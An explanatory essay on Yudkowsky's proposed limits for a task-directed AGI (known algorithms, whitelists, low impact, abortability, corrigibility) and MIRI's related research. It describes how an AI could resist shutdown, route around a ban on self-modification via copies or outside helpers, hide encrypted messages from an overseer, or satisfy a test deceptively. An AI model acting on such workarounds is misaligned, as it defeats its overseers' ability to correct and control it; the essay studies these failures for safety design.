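# Design Properties Proposed for a Minimal Task-Directed AGI, and What Became of Them

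## What is a task-directed AGI, and why limit it?

A task-directed AGI, or Task AGI, is a proposed artificial general intelligence (an AI that can reason about nearly any subject) that carries out a series of orders from people, each of which it can finish. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described it between 2015 and 2017 on Arbital, a wiki he used to explain AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He also listed limits that might make such a system safer. For example, its developers might use only algorithms they understand, or forbid any effect on the world that isn't on an approved list. Such limits would take away some of the system's power, so whether they are justified depends on what Yudkowsky wanted it to do.

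### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Yudkowsky started from a typology by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted powerful AIs into "castes" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises the castes. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own initiative to pursue objectives that may be far in the future.

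The castes differ little in what they could ultimately do. Bostrom held that each could more or less emulate the others, and he saw only a fine line between genies and sovereigns. Even an oracle has goals. Yudkowsky had argued years earlier, in a passage Grace quotes, that a system has to steer its own search for knowledge to find good answers to hard questions. On Grace's reading, one of the main differences among the castes is how much oversight people keep over what the system does.

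Yudkowsky adopted Bostrom's genie but changed its definition. In an early wording on Arbital, the users would find short-term strategies with good long-term results, and the AI would carry them out. Arbital's later *Task-directed AGI* instead requires each order to be limited in scope, so that the AGI can accomplish it with bounded effort and resources. Bostrom's definition allows a genie to be told to make as many paperclips as possible, but a Task AGI could not take that order because it has no end. One reader of the wiki objected to the new name because "task AI" suggests a system without autonomy, whereas the definition allows an agent to work unattended, provided that it stops when the result is good enough.

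### What makes an order a task

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. Yudkowsky used Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice" story to show why this condition is harder to meet than it looks. In the story, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick pours in water until the workshop floods.

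Suppose that the broomstick maximises expected utility: it gives every possible outcome a score and picks the plan with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Let the score U be 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise. The goal concerns one cauldron, it has a deadline, and a few buckets seem enough to reach the top score. It is still not a task. Because U can only be 0 or 1, the expected utility of a plan is simply the probability that the cauldron ends up full, and a sensible reasoner never puts that probability at exactly 1. A camera might be faulty, or a memory wrong. One more bucket might raise the figure from 0.9990 to 0.9991. There can then be an endless series of plans π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each more laborious than the last, with

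E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

and the broomstick chooses the most laborious one within its power.

Capping the score therefore does not help, so Yudkowsky changed the decision rule instead. The broomstick now accepts any plan with E[U | π] ≥ 0.95, carries it out and does no more. He tentatively called this "finally a taskish process". However, flooding the workshop also passes the test, and the rule does not protect the world after 1 p.m. Every process inside the AI would have to be bounded too, since a single routine that improved memory efficiency as far as possible would bring back the endless series. A bounded goal makes further safety features easier to add, but on this account it still needs them.

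### Painting all cars pink

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives a standard example of what those features must achieve. A person could safely ask a safe Task AGI to paint all the cars on Earth pink, and it would *just* paint them pink.

Suppose programmers want an AI to paint all cars pink. The AI first has to identify that goal. If the programmers put a picture of a pink car in front of a webcam and say "do this", the AI receives only pixels, and it might aim to produce more pink pixels or to make people take pictures of cars. Even with the right goal, it must not paint everything in sight to be sure of covering every car, fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, or build a second AI that does so. Telling it to change as little else as possible creates new ways to fail. It could keep changes small by freezing everything within reach, or by altering people's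 brains so that nobody notices the new colour.

Some requirements are closer to ordinary engineering. The AI must not run people over or choose poisonous paint because it is cheaper. It needs an abort button, and if it has built self-replicating machines to do the painting, the button must stop those too. It should not aim to improve itself or gather resources beyond what the job requires, and it should ask before developing any new technology.

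### Why a Task AGI might be easier to make safe

Yudkowsky gave four reasons for trying to build a safe Task AGI rather than a safe sovereign. The first is that a Task AGI can consult its users before and during the work. He noted that this helps only where the AI recognises an ambiguity. Grace further argued that a genie that is wrong about its users' values, and has no sign that it is wrong, cannot point out the one detail in a plan that they would hate.

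He also argued that a Task AGI needs only enough power to do its tasks, so its makers can limit its abilities, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Tasks also end, which leaves no open-ended pressure to do more. And a task may be easier to specify than everything people care about, though even "cure cancer" is difficult to explain to an AI with all its implied conditions, such as not killing the patients.

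These arguments concern the structure of the problem and have no experimental support. Yudkowsky claimed only that the change might reduce the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In the comments on Arbital, he put the probability that a sovereign is much harder to build at more than 50%. He also thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, in which case a sovereign would be perhaps 1% harder. In the same exchange, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the restriction adds enough safety to justify its drawbacks.

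Yudkowsky himself named moral hazard as a drawback of a Task AGI. Its operators face temptation for as long as it runs, because it obeys them every time they use it, whereas the makers of a sovereign face temptation chiefly during development, when they may not yet hold any special power. Bostrom had a similar worry about dependence on a single human, which was one reason he doubted that the castes have an obvious order of safety. Grace added that somebody has to be there to give instructions and consent, and that if that person must understand every decision, the system may be too slow to compete with unsupervised AIs.

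Yudkowsky also advised researchers to think about sovereigns first, although he suspected that they were impossibly hard in practice. Researchers who start with Task AGIs may dismiss some problems too early. Starting with sovereigns gives them a fuller list of problems, which they can then use to check which ones a particular Task AGI design makes easier.

### Pivotal acts and the least dangerous design

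A perfectly safe AI is easy to make if nobody needs it to achieve anything. Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives the example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Yudkowsky feared that if one careful project built a harmless AGI, less careful projects would still build dangerous ones. On this view, a Task AGI was worth building if it could perform a pivotal act, a single achievement large enough to change that prospect. The page defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The word "pivotal" originally covered catastrophes as well, but by late 2021 researchers had narrowed it to the good cases.

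In the page's main example, a Task AGI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would experience about 27 years per day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would be working much faster than everyone else. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis does not count, because dangerous AGI would remain just as likely afterwards.

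Yudkowsky kept the definition strict because people can argue that almost any project is relevant to the far future through some chain of indirect effects. He considered an AI that can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance. Its advances in mathematics may help alignment research, but only as one contribution among a great many. According to the page, the central question for all limited AI is therefore which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if it did that and not some other things. The question is hard because most achievements of that size seem to require general cognitive abilities.

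Arbital's *Minimality principle* makes the same concern a design rule. Yudkowsky assumed that every increase in the power of the first AGI adds some danger. He concluded that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. He measured a plan's danger by the thinking it requires of the AGI, not by how risky its physical steps appear. The principle also applies inside the system. Searching for strategies across every possible subject is dangerous, so routine work should search within one subject, and wider searches should be rare, visible to the operators and subject to their permission. MIRI (2017), in a fundraising post, adopted the phrase "minimal aligned AGI" for a related goal. Some readers took this to mean an AGI with the bare minimum of alignment work, but "minimal" describes the AGI.

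The idea of a pivotal act has drawn criticism. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch agreed that humanity should change course substantially, but objected to getting the whole change from one person, institution or AI. He argued that an organisation's mere willingness to attempt this has bad effects, which might outweigh the benefit or prevent the act. A critic in the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic interventions.

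Yudkowsky's later view raises a different problem for the proposal. In his *AGI Ruin* list (2022), he still set the minimum at an AGI that performs some pivotal feat of superhuman engineering. But he also wrote, in a passage that Critch quoted and answered, "There are no pivotal weak acts." If he is right, the least capable AGI that would be of any use is already dangerous, and its limits must be strong enough to hold in a system that could defeat weak limits.

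### Why limits may not hold by themselves

Instrumental convergence is the main reason to expect an AI to work against its limits. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defined it as the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and keeping their present goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Arbital's *Shutdown problem* gives the example of an AI that has a reason to avoid shutdown even though its goal is only to bring a user coffee. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* treats this tendency as a default that designers can in principle avert, but only by deliberately building in an exception.

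A property of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent would preserve it when free to rewrite its own code or build a successor. Yudkowsky noted in *Reflective stability* that a paperclip maximiser is stable, since it would only build other paperclip maximisers. The broomstick with the 0.95 rule is not stable, because it accepts any plan that is likely enough to fill the cauldron, including building a maximiser to do the job. So the rule that limits the order to a task does not ensure that the agent will keep treating it as one.

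In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite default incentives to resist shutdown or changes to its preferences. They analysed utility functions meant to make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it. The agent also had to pass this behaviour on to any subsystem it created. MIRI's *New paper* announcement (2014) acknowledged that none of the proposals met all the requirements.

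### From a name to a working limit

Operationalising a limit of this kind means turning it from a phrase into something people can check, which can be done to four degrees. At the lowest, someone has named the property and described it in words. At the second, someone has defined it formally, as with the decision rule for the cauldron. At the third, researchers have shown it in a toy setting, such as a small simulated world. At the highest, developers use it in deployed systems. Arbital's *Open subproblems* proposed similar kinds of work: mathematical analysis precise enough for others to criticise, toy models that might reveal something experts had not predicted, and trials within contemporary machine learning.

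A limit can be in daily use without any evidence on whether it would hold against a highly capable optimiser. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in the comments on the same page. A simple learning system might appear to grasp a concept perfectly because its test problems resemble its training problems. "But you're not testing the mission-critical part of the assumption", he imagined replying. Christiano thought it an empirical question which of these problems learning systems would find hard. Another comment there describes an example from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team had trained a robot to recognise a block in a slot and then to produce that result, but the robot held the block where it only looked to its cameras as if it were in the slot. Adding data on the position of the robot's joints apparently fixed the fault. A weak system can therefore expose a real problem, but the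 success of this repair is little evidence that it would work on a system that could find subtler ways to satisfy the same test.

Omohundro (2008) had already described how such a system might get around an aversion to changing its own code that its designers had given it. Improvements would still help it reach its goals, so it has a reason to obtain them without triggering the aversion. It might build an improved copy of itself, hand the work to an outside assistant, or run a new program in a layer on top of the old one. A test of whether a system would do this is informative only if the system is able to look for such workarounds. According to Arbital, machine learning algorithms as of 2016 did not seem to be in the range where instrumental convergence should start to appear, so a limit that held in those systems had not yet been tested against the pressure it was meant to withstand.

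## Which properties did the lists ask for?

Yudkowsky does not seem to have published a canonical list of the limits he wanted. He spread them over several Arbital pages between 2015 and 2017, and gave some limits no more than a line. He came closest to a full list in 2022, in a work of fiction. Across these writings, he proposed five main limits: known algorithms, no self-modification, whitelists of what the AI may do, bounded knowledge, and transparency to the operators. He also proposed several companion properties, such as mild optimization and low impact, which govern how the AI pursues its task.

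### The Arbital pages

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* names three subtypes of Task AGI, each limited in a different way. Bostrom's oracle only answers questions, possibly from a restricted set. A known-algorithm AI modifies itself very weakly or not at all, so its algorithms and internal representations stay mostly known and mostly stable. A behaviorist genie might understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology, but it models human minds only in very limited ways or not at all.

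The last two subtypes have their own Arbital pages. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* (KANSI) describes a scenario in which the first AI of pivotal power runs on algorithms that people understand and does not extensively modify itself. Its advantage over other AIs might come just from a very large computing cluster. *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that cannot model minds in more detail than "some whitelisted class of models" allows. The name refers to the behaviorist psychologists of B. F. Skinner's time, who avoided discussing what goes on inside the mind. According to Arbital's summary, this limit might reduce the danger that the AI manipulates its users psychologically, or that it builds models of people so detailed that the models are themselves sapient.

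Other limits appear on the *Task-directed AGI* page only as brief entries. Epistemic exclusion is the problem of building an AI that never knows, or wants to know, what is inside your basement, whatever else it learns. "Transparency" is a single word in a list of further problems. A neighbouring entry gives some idea of what Yudkowsky meant. He wanted the AI to explain things to its programmers without searching for the explanation they would score highest, presumably because that explanation might be persuasive but untrue.

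Yudkowsky posted his most detailed set of requirements, *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, on 15 March 2016 and updated it on 14 April. Alongside its requirements for the job of painting cars pink, the page lists problems that he thought might be ready for technical research. One is conservatism, which means that the AI should learn a simple rule that fits the examples it has seen and admits as few other things as possible. A related problem is to make the AI prefer plans similar to ones on a whitelist or to events that already happen in its surroundings. Another is to make the AI notice when its training examples fit more than one simple concept and ask the user which one was intended.

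A longer list on the same page adds "plan transparency" and what Arbital calls "epistemic-only hypotheticals". With the latter, an AI asked how it might in principle paint cars pink should answer without starting to plan how to persuade the programmers to paint things pink. In February 2017, Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* discussed limitation as a strategy in its own right and explained why it is harder than it looks.

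### Mild optimization, low impact and abortability

An AI that optimizes mildly stops once it has done a task well enough. If asked to paint one car pink, it paints one car and does not look for ways to raise its score further.

A low-impact AI tries to avoid large bad effects by avoiding all needlessly large effects. The hope is that "big" will be easier to define than "bad", which depends on nearly everything people value. The AI could also check any big effect with its user before going ahead.

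A plan is abortable if the AI can readily switch it, at any point, to one with very little net effect on the world. In *Abortable plans*, last edited in March 2016, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that paints with self-replicating machines. For its plan to be abortable, the AI must design the machines from the start so that an abort instruction makes all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves. The AI could then abort halfway through the plan and leave the world nearly as it was.

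### The list of 2022

Yudkowsky's fictional list comes from dath ilan, an imaginary civilisation with an advanced theory of AI. Its experts do not think it wise to build a limited AI just in case they need one, but they have worked out the principles so that they could build one quickly if they had to. The list offers no proofs or experiments, but it names several limits that were only implicit in the Arbital pages.

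Whitelisting becomes a general rule. Wherever the system draws a boundary, inside itself or in the outside world, it should rule things in rather than out. The Arbital pages had applied whitelisting more narrowly, to models of minds and to plans.

Bounded knowledge appears as "domaining". The AI should work out only what it needs to know for its task, and most of its searches should stay within one subject. The stated reason is that many of the threats come from reasoning across subjects. For example, the AI should not think about its operators while it designs a molecular tool. Behaviorism appears under the same name, with an added justification. An AI that can imagine hostile minds might also imagine that they are testing or threatening it, and change its plans to suit them.

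Two principles concern what the operators can see and do. "Conceptual legibility" means that the AI should think, as far as possible, in concepts that have short descriptions in the operators' language, so that people can read its internal state directly instead of depending on messages the AI designed to make them feel they understood a plan. "Operator-looping" means that people should carry out any vital or dangerous step of the thinking that they can do themselves, unless this would make the AI too slow to be useful.

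The list also makes the older companion properties more exact:

- A bounded task needs bounded steps, so the AI might look for ten members of a category and never all of them, or think about a strategy for five minutes and then stop.
- Scores should run from 0 to 1, and the AI should raise an error if an event with a probability below, say, 0.0001% still seems important enough to affect its plan.
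- Where possible, separate copies of the AI should handle separate short stages of the work, and no copy should look beyond the end of its own stage.
- A different component should check each plan for long-range effects and answer only yes or no, because a planner that could use the answers might learn to search for plans that pass.
- If an ordinary banana will do, the AI should not engineer a special one.

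Two other entries do not fit easily under limits on ability. One is that the AI should have no conscious experience, for moral reasons. The other is that its design should not be close to one that would work against its operators' values, because an AI that represented those values perfectly might start minimising them if a sign were flipped.

Under the final principle, the AI would understand the general purpose of all these safeguards, so that it could add any its designers forgot. The experts of dath ilan advise against trying this in an AI built quickly. Yudkowsky had suggested a similar idea in 2017, describing limitation as a precaution that an agent would want to build into its own imperfectly aligned assistant.

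The table covers both periods. In the last column, dangers that Yudkowsky did not name are inferred from the property and marked as inferred.

| Property | Meaning | Where Yudkowsky stated it | Danger it should remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known algorithms | The AI runs on algorithms that its makers understand. | *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* | Important processes become too obscure to monitor. |
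| No self-modification | The AI does not extensively change itself. | *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* | The AI changes until its makers no longer understand it. |
| Whitelisting | Boundaries specify what is permitted and exclude the rest. | *Behaviorist genie*, for models of minds; *Open subproblems*, for plans; 2022 list, as a general rule | Designers fail to forbid something harmful (inferred). |
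| Conservatism | The AI stays close to its examples and to ordinary methods. | *Open subproblems*; 2022 list | The AI makes a poisonous burrito that fits the learned rule. |
| Epistemic exclusion | The AI never learns about a chosen part of the world. | *Task-directed AGI* | The AI uses knowledge that its task does not require (inferred). |
| Behaviorism | The AI models minds only in permitted detail. | *Behaviorist genie*; 2022 list | The AI manipulates its users or creates sapient models of people. |
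| Domaining | The AI learns what its task needs and keeps subjects apart. | 2022 list | Reasoning across subjects produces threats. |
| Transparency | Operators can inspect the AI's plans and reasoning. | *Task-directed AGI*; *Open subproblems*, for plans; 2022 list, as legibility | The AI persuades people to accept a plan that they cannot understand. |
| Operator-looping | People do the critical thinking that they are able to do. | 2022 list | The AI makes a dangerous judgement alone (inferred). |
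| Ambiguity identification | The AI notices when its examples fit several concepts and asks. | *Open subproblems* | The AI pursues the wrong concept. |
| Taskishness | The goal and every process inside the AI are bounded. | *Task (AI goal)*; 2022 list | The AI spends endless effort on tiny gains. |
| Mild optimization | The AI stops at a good enough result. | *Open subproblems*; 2022 list | The AI finds extreme solutions and exploits loopholes. |
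| Low impact | The AI avoids needlessly large effects. | *Open subproblems*; 2022 list | A harmless task causes large side effects. |
| Abortability | Operators can cancel a plan and whatever it has set in motion. | *Abortable plans*; 2022 list | Machines keep working after the AI shuts down. |

### Two obstacles to limiting an AGI

A limit is attractive because it can prevent dangerous thinking from starting. In 2017, Yudkowsky expressed the rule as "don't run the search", which means designers no longer have to make sure that the search returns a safe answer. This fits his minimality principle, that designers should build the least dangerous AI that can do the job. However, he saw two obstacles.

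The first is instrumental convergence, meaning here the pressure to gain more abilities and resources, which arises in many different situations. A car-painting AI could finish sooner with more computers, more paint factories or a better planning routine. If its designers remove its reason to build factories, it still has reasons to acquire computers and improve its planning. Yudkowsky concluded that designers would presumably have to avert the pressure "all over the place".

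The second obstacle is that a general intelligence may have no separate parts for separate subjects. Its ability to think about cars comes from the same general machinery as its ability to think about planes, so its makers cannot build the first well and the second badly. Similarly, an AI that learns enough chemistry to choose a safe paint may have learned enough to make a poison.

Yudkowsky applied this to a common proposal to limit an AI's ambitions by removing its "drive" or "emotion". The proposal assumes that ambition has its own component, but the standard model of an expected utility agent has no separate drive to remove. The agent chooses an ambitious plan because that plan has the highest expected score. Designers therefore need to understand the AI's internal processes well enough to know which abilities they can separate cleanly.

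Some of the properties affect the AI's goals as well as its capabilities, which is why Yudkowsky described taskishness and low impact as hybrids of alignment and limitation. A successful impact penalty, for example, would leave the AI with no incentive to carry out a larger plan. This would weaken the pressure behind the first obstacle, but only if designers could define the penalty correctly.

### How the properties depend on one another

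Known algorithms would support several of the other limits. According to Arbital, a KANSI design would make it much simpler to limit dangerous capabilities and to keep the AI's properties stable. A reply in the comments gives part of the reason, which is that familiar algorithms may make the AI's representations transparent enough for people to monitor its thoughts. This transparency would also help limit the AI's knowledge. To stop an AI from modelling minds, its makers need to recognise a model of a mind inside it, which is easier if they know how the AI represents things. Nobody had built a powerful KANSI system to test these claims.

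Self-modification could undo that advantage. If the AI replaced its algorithms with ones nobody understood, the monitoring would have to work on those too. Behaviorism might help here, because an AI that cannot think in detail about AI minds may be bad at designing its own successor. Arbital lists recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable, among the dangers associated with advanced models of minds. Behaviorism would still leave most of the other problems of building a safe Task AGI unsolved.

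The properties can also interfere with each other. Yudkowsky, in *Task identification problem*, noted that if an AI's algorithms are fixed and known, its operators might have to describe a task through labelled examples, even if ordinary language would be more convenient. Conservatism would then be more important, since the AI would learn what the task is entirely from those examples.

Behaviorism can make instructions harder to interpret, because people often work out what an instruction means by thinking about the person who gave it. In the comments on Arbital, Christiano doubted that an AI could carry out instructions without being able to predict its user well. Yudkowsky replied that a conservative, low-impact AI might make a burrito safely even if it could not predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. It would avoid needless effects and report the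 large ones it expected. On this account, low impact and questions to the user partly replace a detailed model of human values.

Low impact in turn needs mild optimization. An AI that tried as hard as possible to reduce its impact might find strange ways to lower the measured value. Arbital's examples are freezing the universe and editing people's brains so that they do not notice the AI's effects. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep its impact reasonably small and then stop trying to reduce it further. Abortability needs low impact because the definition of an abortable plan uses a measure of impact. Operator-looping needs legibility because people cannot take over a step in the AI's thinking if they cannot follow it.

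### What MIRI turned into research problems

In May 2016 MIRI announced, in *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus* (MIRI 2016), that three people, half of its team, would spend most of their time on the new program for at least a year. The program's agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues 2016), followed in July and set out eight research topics. Some concerned how to specify the right goal, and others how to avoid harm when the goal is slightly wrong.

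Conservatism, ambiguity identification, low impact and mild optimization each became a research topic. MIRI illustrated the difference between the first two with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and must decide whether the cat is food. A robot that identifies ambiguity asks a person, while a conservative robot assumes that cats are not food, which is close to how a whitelist works. MIRI added that it was unclear how to formalise such reasoning.

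Taylor and colleagues pointed to an existing formal method for handling ambiguity, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that still seems plausible and classifies a new case only if all of them agree. Otherwise it asks a person. Under certain conditions, it makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions. However, efficient versions existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is correct.

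They also described a formal proposal for measuring impact. Let V be a summary of the state of the world, π the policy the AI is considering, and ∅ a policy of doing nothing in particular. The impact of π is the distance D between the values of V that the AI expects under each policy:

impact(π) = D( P(V | π), P(V | ∅) )

Suppose the AI must build a house for its operator. Moving in may affect the operator's life and the local economy for years, and the formula counts all of this as impact. The AI could therefore lower its impact score by building the house and keeping the operator out. The paper suggested that researchers might use a model of cause and effect to exempt changes that follow from achieving the goal. But this would also exempt some bad results, such as the collapse of a badly designed house.

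For mild optimization, the paper discussed Taylor's earlier proposal of a quantilizer, an agent that ranks its possible actions by their chance of success and chooses at random from, for example, the top 1%. It is less likely than a maximizer to pick an extreme action. However, it is difficult to choose a starting distribution of actions that is safe to sample from and still contains enough good solutions in its top 1%. Taylor and colleagues also proposed testing agents on Atari-like games with deliberate bugs, to find designs that score well without exploiting the bugs. Game developers already used a crude form of mild optimization, often limiting how far ahead a computer opponent searched so that people could enjoy playing against it.

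The agenda had no separate topic for transparency, which it covered as related work under "informed oversight", the problem of training an AI to act in ways that its overseer can assess accurately. An overseer may fail at this even if it is more intelligent than the AI. For example, an AI that produces pictures of cats might hide encrypted messages in their least significant bits, and an overseer without the key could not tell such a picture from one with no message. The agenda reviewed methods for explaining classifications and for learning short, readable lists of rules. It called more transparent systems a good first step, but noted that this work had not yet dealt with a highly capable AI that might manipulate its supervisors.

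Self-modification came up under two topics. If designers could build an AI that did not try to modify itself or outsource its computation to other machines, they might be able to tune its abilities until it could achieve only results that were good enough. Building such an AI depends on averting instrumental incentives, the eighth topic. Existing proposals dealt with particular incentives, such as the incentive to interfere with a shutdown button, and had major shortcomings. Taylor and colleagues hoped for a general solution, which might also remove the incentive to acquire more computing power.

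The agenda contained no topic on known algorithms, whitelists or bounded knowledge. It gave no reason for these omissions, though it did not claim that its eight topics were exhaustive. But its introduction set a standard that counts against some limits on knowledge. The agenda sought methods that would still work on far more capable systems, so it considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if that solution depended critically on the AI's ignorance of a fact it could discover. A behaviorist genie that could learn to model its operators but had not yet done so would fail this standard. Epistemic exclusion is a stronger requirement because the AI must not want to know, and the agenda did not examine whether anyone could build such an AI.

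## Can a powerful AI run on known algorithms and not modify itself?

A KANSI design combines two of Yudkowsky's limits, known algorithms and no extensive self-modification. In Arbital's example, the builders run algorithms similar to deep learning on a computing cluster the size of Google's or Amazon's. The AI becomes able to work out how proteins fold and to build nanotechnology. People continuously monitor its processes and every problem it tries to solve.

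Using known algorithms and ruling out self-modification would make it easier to limit the AI's capabilities and keep its properties stable. It would also simplify ontology identification, the problem of connecting a goal stated in human terms to the concepts the AI uses internally. If those concepts stay the same, the makers presumably have to find the connection only once.

In exchange, the makers give up whatever the AI could have gained by improving itself. Nobody knows how large that gain would be or how early it would come. If it is small, a careful project with a large cluster might reach pivotal capability first with a KANSI design. If it is large, perhaps no reasonable level of effort and coordination would let a KANSI project get there first. This was one of several reasons MIRI did not confine its research to KANSI designs.

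### Why a ban on self-modification may not be enough

Yudkowsky argued that builders who merely intend to make a non-self-improving AI may not get one, and he used the calculator to explain why. People cannot edit their own brain functions, and they do not always think the way they want to. For instance, they are slow at arithmetic. But people choose actions for their results, so they can plan around this obstacle like any other, and they built calculators from the materials they had. They now do arithmetic by a different method, although their brains work as before.

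An AI that may not edit its code could do the same. The ban leaves a gap between how the AI thinks and how it would prefer to think, and the AI could use anything nearby that can compute to close it. Omohundro had already described similar workarounds. Arbital adds that an AI with a large gap might need constant supervision to prevent them, and that some might still get past the supervisors. Yudkowsky therefore wanted researchers to study self-modification even if they planned to forbid it. They might then build an AI that has little to gain from a workaround because it already thinks roughly as it would choose to.

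The argument applies only to an AI that can recognise a weakness in its own thinking and plan around it. For such an AI, a ban on self-modification is also hard to word. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action separate the agent cleanly from its environment, whereas a real agent is a physical part of the world it acts on. A written list, a script that sorts data and a newly trained neural network can all do part of an agent's thinking. An AI barred from using any of them would be of little use, so its makers would have to decide which aids are ordinary tools and which amount to a new mind.

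### Is self-modification different from AI research?

In the comments on the KANSI page, Christiano objected that he saw no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design. Researchers already use powerful software to build AI. That software will improve, and at some point human involvement will stop helping. Depending on the tools, people might have more control over the systems they build, or less. The economist Robin Hanson had described a similar loop in 2008, in which companies use tools to improve other tools and these chains of improvement can form cycles. His description appeared in posts that he and Yudkowsky later published as a book.

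Christiano argued that if developers can align the AI systems of year N, letting those systems help design the systems of year N+1 does not make alignment significantly harder. And if an AI designs successors against its makers' wishes, they have already lost control of it, so they lose little more when it succeeds. He could see the distinction between KANSI and other AI mattering only on an extreme view of how fast AI would take off, where an AI that arose unnoticed inside a careful project might quickly become powerful enough to threaten the project. He grouped KANSI with other plans to build inefficient AI and coordinate to avoid competition from better methods. He thought such plans would fail unless the whole world became convinced that its situation was dire.

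Yudkowsky replied that he expected AI algorithms that create other AI algorithms to help with capability but contribute nothing to alignment and control. He cited Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which achieved some self-improvement but left all the control problems to Lenat. He added that KANSI would matter if AGI became possible before AI-designed AI gave a huge advantage. A large organisation with a lead could then avoid any method that made important subprocesses very hard to understand, and still not fall behind a smaller competitor.

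Eurisko is weak evidence for this. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a forum post, says that Lenat wrote the program in the early 1980s and that it reportedly became champion at a wargame and designed good integrated circuits. But Lenat never released the source code, and his introductory paper does not make clear even what its main loop looked like. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check why Lenat had to handle the control problems himself, or whether they would recur in a different kind of system.

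Christiano suggested a more specific reason why AI might help less with alignment than with AI design. Developers can test whether a new design performs better, but they may have to consult a person to check alignment work, which could become a major burden. He accepted that this might give humans a comparative advantage in alignment work, but thought AI's help would still be worth something. He also granted that many rounds of AI design would make the control problem materially harder, and that keeping the same designs for longer can make it easier in some respects. He saw keeping the same designs as one more way to gain a little safety by giving up some efficacy, not as a difference in kind.

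### What counts as a known algorithm?

Another commenter asked about an AI that keeps replacing its initial features, the patterns it uses to describe data, with better ones it discovers. It never edits its program, but eventually it no longer describes the world in the terms its makers gave it. Whether it counts as KANSI depends on what "algorithm" means. For a neural network, the word could refer to the training procedure, the architecture or the computation the trained network has learned.

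The training procedure is the rule that adjusts the network. In its simplest form, gradient descent, the rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

where θ is the list of weights (the numbers that determine the network's behaviour), L measures its error on the training data, and η sets the size of each step. The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers and the arithmetic that each one performs. The learned computation is what the network actually does with an input once training has set the weights.

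Developers choose the training procedure and the architecture, so they know both, but they don't write the computation the network learns. They can inspect every weight without being able to tell what method the network uses to answer a question, although interpretability research can recover parts of it. A system trained by a fixed procedure can also surpass its makers' abilities. As Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note in *Hyperagents* (2026), programs reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against themselves, while their learning algorithms remained fixed and human-designed.

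Yudkowsky did not count gradient descent as self-modification in the relevant sense because, he wrote, in the systems of the time it did not change the algorithm so much that people no longer understood what was going on. But the monitoring he hoped for requires knowledge of the learned computation, which developers of current neural networks mostly lack. They know the training procedures and architectures they use, but no one has yet developed the kind of known algorithm that would bring KANSI's main benefits.

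### When does an agent leave its goals alone?

Researchers who study self-modification formally have mostly asked whether an agent would change its goals. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) adapted AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that learns to act in any computable environment. Their agents could alter their own inputs through a "delusion box", and the environment could read and overwrite their code. They compared agents that sought reward, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. Under reasonable circumstances, the reward-seeking agent behaved exactly like one whose only task was to preserve its own code. Once an agent can give itself full reward, little except damage to its code can reduce that reward. Such an agent leaves its code alone, but it does nothing useful for its makers.

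*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers an agent that changes itself only if the change strictly increases expected value, as judged by its present utility function. The paper proves that this agent will not modify its utility function. The core of the reasoning is short. Let V_u(π) be the value of following policy π from now on, measured by the present utility function u. Let π_u be the best policy for u, and π_w the best policy for some other utility function w. Then

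V_u(π_u) ≥ V_u(π_w)

because no policy does better by u than the one that is best for u. Adopting w cannot bring a strict increase, so the agent keeps u.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modeled an agent whose actions each have two parts. One affects the environment, and the other chooses the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. They concluded, more generally, that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

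Each half of this condition prevents a different failure. If an AI with the goal of painting cars judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, it can get the maximum score by switching to a function that gives that score for doing nothing. If it uses its current utility function but assumes that the function will never change, it may take an action that alters its goals and fail to account for the resulting loss.

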